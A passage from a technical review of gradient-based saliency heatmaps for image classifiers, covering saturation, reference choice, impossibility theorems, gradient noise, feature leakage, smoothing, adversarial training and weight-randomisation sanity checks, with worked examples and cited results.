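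This doesn't prove that the individual derivatives are small. If brightening the whole image slightly leaves the score unchanged, then

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\approx 0$$

and large positive and negative terms could cancel in this sum. But Sundararajan and colleagues also plotted the average size of the derivatives for one photograph, of a reflex camera, and it fell almost to zero at higher brightness. Softmax probably accounts for some of that fall, because the network was more than 99% sure of its answer and softmax shrinks all the derivatives when the probability is close to 1.

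The sensitivity heatmap for the same photograph mostly highlighted areas above and to the left of the camera. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the probability of "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant and that the gradient had failed to find the important pixels.

The experiment shows that the network didn't need those areas, but the network could still have been sensitive to them, because black is only one of many things that could replace them. The heatmap explained the probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes, so some of the highlighted pixels may have been places where a small change would have raised another class's logit.

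Sundararajan and colleagues also ran a removal test on 150 photographs. Removing the top 10% of pixels as ranked by Integrated Gradients lowered the score more than removing the top 10% as ranked by the gradient, as expected from saturation.

### What is lost with the sign

Taking the absolute value or the square of the gradient also hides whether a feature counts for or against the class, as the word-deletion tests showed. For example, in a newsgroup post that Samek and colleagues' network classified as medical, LRP gives negative values to "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which suggest that the post is about space. The sensitivity heatmap doesn't show that these words are evidence against the decision.

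Keeping the derivative's sign doesn't fully solve this, because the sign of a contribution also depends on the reference. In a linear model, a pixel with weight w, value x and reference value r contributes w(x − r). If the weight is −4, the value is 1 and the reference value is 3, the contribution is −4 × (1 − 3) = 8. Brightening this pixel would lower the score, but its current value supports the class because it is darker than the reference. With a black reference, the two signs always agree in a linear model, since no pixel is darker than black.

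### From one pixel to a region

A removal test usually replaces many pixels at once. The gradient offers an estimate of the effect:

$$\text{fall in the score}\approx\sum_{i\in\text{region}}(x_i-r_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Sensitivity analysis gives only the size of each derivative. It leaves out how much each pixel changes and in which direction, and it can't show when effects cancel. If two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of 4 and −4, brightening both by the same tiny amount leaves the score unchanged, but their squared derivatives add 32 to the region's total.

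Even the full estimate holds only for small changes. For turning pixel A black in the toy network, it is double the actual fall.

Large regions add another difficulty, because the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the others. A grey square of 9 by 9 pixels has 81 derivatives but 3,240 pairs of pixels, and the gradient doesn't show how the two pixels in a pair interact over a large change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that a picture of a bicycle is still recognisable if any single pixel is missing, but much less so without a wheel. The wheel can therefore be decisive even if every pixel in it has a tiny derivative. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead.

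These are reasons to expect errors, but they don't show how large the errors are in practice. In the region-based test by Blücher and colleagues, sensitivity analysis still did slightly better than Integrated Gradients.

### In defence of the gradient

For questions about small changes, the gradient is the right tool. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made this precise with a measure called infidelity. The experimenter chooses a set of changes I to the image and checks how well the heatmap R predicts their effects:

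$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(\sum_i I_iR_i-\big(S(x)-S(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

A lower score is better, and the best heatmap depends on the changes made to the pixels. If the changes affect one pixel at a time and shrink toward zero, the best heatmap approaches the signed gradient. If they set one pixel at a time to zero, multiplying the best heatmap by the pixel values gives the heatmap that occlusion produces.

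In the example 3a + b, the signed gradient has an infidelity of zero for changes of any size. Setting a to zero changes it by 0.1, and multiplying that by the gradient of 3 gives the output's fall of 0.3. The gradient is enough to predict the effect of a known change, and the ranking goes wrong only because it leaves out this multiplication. Some removal tests don't need the multiplication, as the earlier calculation with zero-average noise showed.

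Small changes matter in practice, as in the adversarial images that Ancona and colleagues mention. An engineer who wants to know where a classifier is vulnerable should look at the gradient, even if the vulnerable pixels contributed nothing to the current score.

Contributions also have a weakness, because they depend on a reference that someone has to choose. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used a black image. For DNA sequences they used the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. The choice can reverse a ranking. When a = 0.1 and b = 2, the contributions in 3a + b relative to a = 0 and b = 0 are 0.3 and 2.0, so b comes first. Relative to a = 1 and b = 2, they are −2.7 and 0, so only a made a difference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025)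 shows that requiring completeness without a reference leads to a contradiction.

Two methods can assign different contributions even when they use the same reference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives the full score of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value, the game theory rule behind SHAP, gives each input ½. The paper calls the choice between them "somewhat subjective".

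Even the zero in the saturation example is defensible. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that the output of a ReLU network is the sum of two parts, one from the inputs and one from the network's constant terms b:

$$S=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}+\sum_k b_k\frac{\partial S}{\partial b_k}$$

At x = 2, the max term in 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is zero, so the constant 1 gets all the credit for the score of 1 and x gets none. Integrated Gradients credits x because it compares the score at x = 2 with the score at x = 0.

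The gradient also depends on the arbitrary choice of units. If someone records b in units ten times larger, its value becomes 0.2 and the same model becomes 3a + 10b. The derivative for b rises from 1 to 10, so b now ranks first, although every prediction is the same and the contributions are still 0.3 and 2.0. This matters less for images, because all pixels normally use the same scale.

Neither a feature's gradient nor its contribution shows whether the feature carries information about the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which help a model predict the label but carry no information about it themselves. A patient's age is a suppressor variable when a model uses it only to correct for age's effect on blood pressure.

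### The impossibility theorems

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, for piecewise linear models, which include ReLU networks, no single heatmap can in general show both how the score would change and where it came from. They required that the heatmap stay the same while the input stays within one linear piece, as the gradient does, and that the score can be calculated from the heatmap and the input. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and one constant, so a heatmap of D numbers can't record them all.

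In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the output has slopes of 1 and 3 for the first and second inputs while both are at most 1, and slopes of 3 and 1 once both are above 1. At (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), the output is therefore three times as sensitive to the first input as to the second. Integrated Gradients gives 2.5 and 3.5 at the first point, which ranks the second input higher, then 4 and 4 at the second point and 10 and 6 at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counter-intuitive, but all three correctly show how the output built up from zero.

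Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, went further. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the values add up to the score minus the reference's score, or minus the average score if there are several reference inputs.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

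Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem is about what happens when one feature changes within some fixed distance of its current value, and it needs two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over that range, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside it. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within the range with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

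Under these conditions, a complete and linear method can give the feature any value, regardless of how the model behaves near the input. Three functions of a single feature show why, with x = 2 and a reference of zero. With only one feature, completeness alone determines its value.

| Function | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Value from any complete method | Derivative at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
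| min(3x, 4 − x) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| max(x, 5 − 5x) | 5 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The first two functions get the same value, but raising x increases one and decreases the other. The first and third functions are identical near x = 2, but one gets 2 and the other gets −3. The value depends on the function's output at the reference, which may be far away.

Now suppose someone uses the heatmap to decide whether raising a feature would raise the score. The theorem considers the models for which their rule works worst:

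$$\text{rate of correct “yes” answers}+\text{rate of correct “no” answers}\le 1$$

No rule that uses only the heatmap can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½ = 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model reacts to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

*Sum-of-Parts* describes this as the unsurprising result that a linear explanation can't capture a model with very many linear pieces. That understates the theorem, since two pieces were enough in the table. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as a limit on every feature attribution method. The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, and only questions about behaviour near the input.

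A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes the worst case, which trained networks may not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, the curves axⁿ − x at x = 1, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear heatmap differs in sign from the slope for between a quarter and a half of these curves. The proposition as printed needs another condition, such as reference inputs that average zero. With n = 2 and a single reference at 0.87, the signs differ for only about 1% of the curves.

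The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, because the gradient's values don't add up to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient always distinguishes features that affect the output from features that barely do, as long as the changes to the input are small enough. Their proposition is too strong because it uses one size of change for all models. The claim holds for any single model that has a derivative at the input, but how small the changes must be depends on the model. For example, a function that is flat at x = 2 and rises steeply from 2.01 has the same derivative at 2 as one that stays flat. So for changes of any fixed size, the gradient can also do no better than guessing in the worst case.

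Their experiments fit this more cautious reading. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether heatmaps could predict the direction of the effect, or predict whether it would be unusually large. Every method, including the gradient, performed close to chance. On five collections of tabular data, such as credit applications, the gradient sometimes did much better than chance, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP rarely did.

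The failure on images is surprising because a 10% change in one pixel seems small enough for a derivative to predict. Single pixels may have had too little effect to measure reliably. When the researchers tried smaller changes, numerical rounding sometimes left the output unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model directly. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and an engineer wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs with different pixel values would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach is impractical for a whole photograph.

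## Why are gradient maps noisy, and do smoothing and robust training help?

Gradient heatmaps usually look speckled because neighbouring pixels get very different values, and a slight change to the image can rearrange the pattern. Backpropagation computes the derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, so the speckle reflects real differences in how strongly the classifier reacts to each pixel. These differences come partly from the network's design and partly from what training leaves undetermined.

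### Units that switch on and off

In the toy network, the third unit switches on when B rises above 3. The gradient then jumps from (2, −4) to (1, −3), although the logit doesn't jump. An image classifier has far more units, so a small change to a photograph can switch many of them on or off.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied these jumps in untrained networks with random weights, 200 ReLU units per layer and a single number as input. The researchers computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, because each unit that switches adds or removes one weight. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so its value at one input gave almost no information about its value at the next, an effect they called shattering.

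The calculation assumes that units are active at random, with half the units in each layer active for any one input and a quarter active for both of two inputs. The derivative is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Of the paths active for one input, half drop out at each layer for the other input, so the correlation between the two derivatives halves with every layer.

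Residual networks such as ResNet-50 add a layer's input to its output, so part of the gradient bypasses the ReLUs. This slows the loss of correlation, especially with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread.

| Network | Correlation after L layers | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1/2)ᴸ | 0.001 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.06 | 0.0000006 |
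| Residual, with batch normalisation | about 1/√L | 0.32 | 0.14 |

These rates apply to random weights and to typical pairs of inputs. If two images are so similar that no unit switches on or off between them, their gradients are identical. Balduzzi and colleagues also expected shattering to lessen during training. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared gradients before and after training and found them uncorrelated, so the speckle in a trained network is not simply left over from its initial weights. Shattering concerns the gradient at different inputs, so it can explain why a heatmap changes when the image barely does, but not, by itself, why neighbouring pixels in one heatmap differ.

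### Patterns from pooling and strides

Image classifiers shrink their feature maps in stages, which creates fine patterns in the gradient during the backward pass. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small block. If a block holds the values 5, 4, 4 and 3, the whole gradient goes back to the 5 and the other three positions get nothing. Average pooling would give each of the four positions a quarter of the gradient.

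A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, so different positions are multiplied by different weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16-by-16 image in which every pixel has the value 1, and a filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient of the summed output is −1 for one pixel in every 2-by-2 block and 1 for the other three. Since the image is uniform, this pattern comes entirely from the filter's grid. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) describes an extreme case in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, where some filters cover one position and skip the next. These filters pass gradient to only a quarter of the positions, although other connections can pass gradient to the rest.

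Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much of a gradient consists of fine, high-frequency patterns. In a ResNet-50, the amount jumped at each max-pooling step. The same happened in an untrained network, and replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the amount. Some of the noise therefore comes from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned.

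They also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used what was left to predict how small changes to the image would affect the output. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, and better than with a shuffled gradient or random noise. This suggests that the fine patterns matter little, but how much they matter depends on the type of change. When the whole image is brightened evenly, the effects of a checkerboard pattern in the gradient largely cancel out, but they add up when the change has the same checkerboard pattern.

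FORGrad tries to reduce the noise in gradient heatmaps by filtering out their high frequencies. It improved the insertion-minus-deletion score of every gradient method tested. Some improvement was to be expected, because the cut-off frequency for each method and network was chosen to maximise that same score on training images.

### Changes that no photograph contains

Training also leaves part of the gradient undetermined. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have equal values in the training images. Then the models x₁, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ give identical outputs on every training image, but their gradients are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (10, −9). The training images can't be used to choose between the models, because their outputs differ only when the two pixels have different values.

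Neighbouring pixels in real photographs differ slightly, so the data only weakly constrain the classifier's response to fine speckle. Shah and colleagues mention a similar, popular account in which adversarial training, described below, aligns the classifier's decision boundary with the directions in which real images vary. They consider their results consistent with this account, but there is little direct evidence for it. They also warn that one earlier demonstration used two-dimensional data and may not carry over to more dimensions.

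### Different logits, same predictions

A further kind of freedom affects any heatmap that explains a logit. Only the differences between logits matter to softmax, so adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

But each logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) concluded in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a single logit's gradient is meaningless on its own.

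Suppose the toy network has a second class whose logit is always 0. The gradients of the two logits are (2, −4) and (0, 0), and sensitivity analysis of the first ranks pixel B above A. Adding 10A to both logits changes the gradients to (12, −4) and (10, 0). Now A ranks first, although the network makes exactly the same predictions as before. The difference between the two gradients is still (2, −4), and so the gradient of the log-probability is unchanged as well:

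$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\,\nabla f_j$$

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a convolutional network. After the model was deliberately altered, its logit heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while its probability heatmaps stayed the same as before. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could also produce such a pair of models, though it does not report observing this. Some evidence favours logits. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), explaining logits located the known answer better than explaining probabilities, both for gradient methods and for those that integrate gradients along a path.

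Even with probabilities, the gradient can change a lot while the model's output barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret take the loss to be the negative log-probability of the right class and add a small, rapid ripple to it, ε sin(mx). With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by as much as 10. The loss gradient is also close to zero when the model is very confident, so a little noise can dominate it.

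Ordinary logit gradients still often trace recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a logit also behaves like a measure of how typical the image is of its class, so its gradient shows how to make the image more typical. To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which brings the network's implied picture of each class closer to the real images. Another used anti-score matching, which does the reverse, and another penalised large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and counted how many a separate classifier recognised.

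| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Anti-score matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |

In a removal test that replaced the least relevant pixels first, heatmaps from the score-matched and penalised networks did best and those from the anti-score-matched network did worst. This fits the paper's explanation, but the penalty produced more recognisable images than score matching did, so the benefit may come simply from making the network's output change less abruptly as the input changes.

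They also used gradients from the altered networks as heatmaps for the ordinary network. Those from the score-matched and penalised networks scored better than the ordinary network's own gradients. A heatmap from another network can't describe quirks that only the ordinary network has, so its higher score probably came from locating the object more cleanly. The result is as much a reason to doubt the test as to doubt the gradient.

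### Marking where the signal might have been

Shah and colleagues asked whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for the task than pixels with small ones. Their test, DiffROAR, extends ROAR, the remove-and-retrain procedure. It ranks the values in each image by the size of the gradient, which is sensitivity analysis, and builds one data set that keeps only the top k% and another that keeps only the bottom k%. It sets everything else to zero, trains a new network on each data set, and compares their accuracy:

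$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%\text{ kept})-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%\text{ kept})$$

If the new networks reach 60% and 65%, the score is −5 points, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. A random ranking has an expected score of zero.

Each score is the average of five runs, with k ranging from 5% to 100%. For a simple fully connected network on SVHN (house numbers), the score was positive at every k. For a similar network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), it was no better than chance. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below about 40%. The ranking ignores the sign of the gradient, so the problem with signed rankings in ROAR can't explain this failure.

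Adversarial training gave much better results. This method searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. The robust networks it produced had positive scores on all four data sets, and the scores rose with the size of the changes allowed in training. With 20% of the values kept, three other convolutional designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, compared with roughly 15 after adversarial training.

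These numbers are hard to interpret for the same reasons as ROAR's. The shape of the mask can reveal the class, and, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained networks may not use the same features as the original.

They therefore built BlockMNIST, a data set with a known answer. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The digit is on top in a random half of the images. Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the lines almost never changed a prediction.

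The gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary gradients marked the empty block because other images have their digit there, an effect they called feature leakage. When they trained new networks on images with the digit always in the top block, the ordinary gradients highlighted only the digit. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

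Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also leaked. Occlusion marks the empty block, which means the logit depends on what is there, even if the predicted class hardly ever does. The gradient may therefore reflect a real sensitivity, since drawing a digit in the empty block would presumably affect the output.

### What the leakage theorem assumes

A simple example shows how leakage can arise. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five always gives the right class, and its gradient with respect to each of them is 1. Sensitivity analysis therefore rates all five equally, although four of them are 0.

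Shah and colleagues proved a more general version, in which blocks of numbers replace the single numbers and every block contains a little noise. The theorem says that the gradient is equally large on every block where the signal can occur and zero on the rest. It relies on several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the layer is infinitely wide.
- Training converges, in which case earlier work shows that it reaches a classifier with the largest possible safety margin.
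- The noise is small, with a scale below 0.01 if there are ten blocks.

The theorem also shows only that at least one such largest-margin classifier has this gradient, so others may not. But an actual network with 10,000 hidden units behaved as predicted on the ten-number example.

The same example shows why robust training might help. If an adversary can change each number by up to 0.35, the sum of the first five can fall from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so simple addition fails. A network can withstand this by ignoring small values, for instance with units that compute max(0, 3x − 1) and a mirrored set for negative signals. On an unaltered input, the four zeros then lie below the threshold and have a gradient of zero, so the gradient map marks only the signal. A robust network trained on these data did produce such a map.

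Shah and colleagues have a conjecture but no proof for the robust case. They propose this threshold for changes of nearly 0.5, but with five possible positions it misclassifies some inputs once the changes exceed 0.4. The conjecture therefore needs correcting, but a higher threshold would fix the problem, so the underlying idea may still be right.

### Averaging signed and squared gradients

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which should help if the speckle is random and hides a stable signal. Where there is no stable signal, a pixel's gradient varies around zero from copy to copy. Averaging 50 copies makes the values about seven times smaller for all such pixels, so their ranking is as random as before.

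Squaring the gradients first changes what the average estimates. It becomes the typical size of the gradient, which can differ a great deal between pixels even if all their averages are zero. For normally distributed gradients that are independent from copy to copy, the relative error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{2/n}$$

or 141% for a single copy and 20% for 50. If neighbouring pixels on an object have similar typical sizes, the squared average fills in the object evenly, whereas a single gradient gives scattered dots. VarGrad works for the same reason.

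This would explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in ROAR, but they probably also benefited from ROAR's bias toward smooth masks. SmoothGrad-Squared had no such lead over SmoothGrad in Brocki and Chung's test without retraining, although the two experiments may have handled signs differently. Blücher and colleagues' comparison better measures the real gain because every method ranked the same 25 regions, so a smooth heatmap couldn't score higher by removing a more solid patch of pixels. Averaging over noisy copies improved the score of sensitivity analysis by only 0.05 in that comparison, so the gain is probably real but much smaller than it appears in ROAR.

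Averaging also leaves some other problems unsolved. SmoothGrad leaked on BlockMNIST, and if someone adds a function to every logit, the averaged heatmap includes that function's average gradient.

### Does smoothing cost faithfulness?

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that smoothing a heatmap misrepresents a network that really does have abrupt changes. They measure speckle by the heatmap's expected frequency, which is the average of its frequencies ω weighted by their power S(ω):

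$$\text{EF}=\int\omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

A higher expected frequency means finer patterns. The researchers estimate the explanation gap, the faithfulness lost through smoothing, as the difference between a method's expected frequency and the plain gradient's.

They also trained networks with softplus in place of ReLU. Softplus has a similar shape but bends gradually, so a unit's slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input increases:

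$$\text{softplus}(x)=\frac1\beta\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

Softplus gets closer to ReLU as β increases. Expected frequency, averaged over ten training runs, rose with β on all four image collections. The table gives the expected frequency, multiplied by 10,000, for two small convolutional networks and two standard ones. The softplus network has β = 0.9.

| Method | Small, ReLU | Small, softplus | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
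|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.202 | 0.294 | 0.222 |

SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by 27% in the small ReLU network, by 6% in the ResNet-50, and by less than 1% in the vision transformer. Changing the activation function halves the expected frequency and creates no gap.

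However, the loss of faithfulness follows largely from how the gap is defined. The plain gradient always has a gap of zero, so any method that makes the heatmap smoother must count as less faithful. The gap also doesn't depend on where the marks are. Turning the plain gradient's heatmap upside down leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so the gap would still be zero. Guided Backpropagation has no measurable gap on the vision transformer, even though its heatmaps looked much the same after experimenters randomised a network's weights. A large gap shows that a method has changed the gradient a lot, but a heatmap with a small gap can still be wrong.

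Softplus avoids the gap by changing the classifier instead of the heatmap. This is useful to someone about to train a network, but it doesn't help to explain a ReLU network already in use.

### Robust training with smoother features

Adversarial training has the same limitation, though it might make both the predictions and the heatmaps more stable. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) cites work that links the two through Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a model's output can change.

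Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first convolutional block, they blur each feature map, mix the blurred maps with learned weights, and add the result to the originals. They compared this method with ordinary training and with adversarial training alone on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each data set, they averaged the heatmap measures over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

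The table shows results for the plain gradient. The ROAD rows show AOPC computed with ROAD's filling, and a higher AOPC is better. Relative output stability compares the change in the heatmap with the change in the logits when the image changes slightly, and lower is better.

| Measure and data | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%), Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
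| Accuracy (%), CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Accuracy (%), ImageNette | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| ROAD, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Relative output stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

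Adversarial training alone barely changed the ROAD scores, although it had a large effect on DiffROAR. Adding the smoothing improved them, most clearly on ImageNette, but ROAD is biased towards smooth heatmaps, and AOPC values from different networks are not strictly comparable. For Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the score fell from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.28 with adversarial training and the smoothing combined.

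Adversarial training worsens the stability scores, and smoothing only partly reverses this, since the ordinary network has the best score on all three data sets. Bhusal and colleagues interpret the scores as showing a hidden drawback of adversarial training that smoothing fixes, but the drawback may be partly an artefact of the measure. Robust training makes the logits change less, so dividing by that change can raise the score even if the heatmap is no less stable. When they compared the heatmaps directly before and after adding noise to the images, the robust networks' heatmaps changed less than the ordinary network's, and those from the combined method changed least.

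The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. It was about ten percentage points on the first two data sets and nearly 30 on ImageNette with the combined method. Srinivas and Fleuret's gradient penalty lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient heatmaps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether a heatmap gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for the combined method. When they saw all three side by side, 58% found the combined method's heatmap the easiest to understand, and 15% chose the ordinary one. The students could not know which pixels each network had used, so their ratings measure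 plausibility, not faithfulness.

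## Do the tests agree, and do good scores mean useful heatmaps?

On CLEVR-XAI's simple questions, Guided Backpropagation scored better than the plain gradient. But when a test scrambles the classifier's weights, the gradient passes and Guided Backpropagation fails, so the two tests can't be measuring the same quality.

### Scrambling the weights

If a heatmap explains a model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure:

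1. Compute the heatmap of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

A method passes if the similarity to its original heatmaps drops quickly as more layers are randomised. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others alone. Another test compares heatmaps from properly trained networks with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set.

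They used an Inception v3 network for ImageNet and smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured the similarity between two heatmaps by rank correlation, with and without the sign. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of the edges.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed, however many layers were random. The heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input stayed similar to the originals when compared by absolute value, but when the sign was kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

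An example with four pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixel values are 0, 0, 10 and 10, the trained network's gradient is (1, −2, 2, −1), and the scrambled network's gradient is (−2, 1, −1, 2). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 20, −10) before scrambling and (0, 0, −10, 20) after. Both heatmaps mark the two bright pixels. Their rank correlation is 0.78 ignoring signs and −1 with signs included. The pixel values shape the heatmap even when the gradient is random, so a person would still see the object in it.

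Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no model. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. A heatmap that mostly reproduces the input image can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

### Sometimes the heatmap should stay the same

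Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct heatmap for a trained network marks the digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, in which case even a perfect method would produce similar heatmaps for both networks.

In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both the images and what the trained network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference over several tasks t in which the image x could appear:

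$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,P(t\mid x)$$

S is the heatmap, M with the index t is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. Using only the ordinary task gives the original test.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, they picked half of the MNIST digits at random and deleted the bottom half of each, and the network had to detect which images were damaged. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, was added, and another learned to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. In a third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

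On all these tasks, the heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation looked different from those of a random network. On the tasks with two objects, both methods marked the object that mattered.

This evidence is a set of example heatmaps, not similarity scores, but one clear example is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. It doesn't show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs. Heatmaps that look the same for a trained and an untrained network do little to help an engineer find out whether training went wrong, even if both are correct.

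### Noise passes easily

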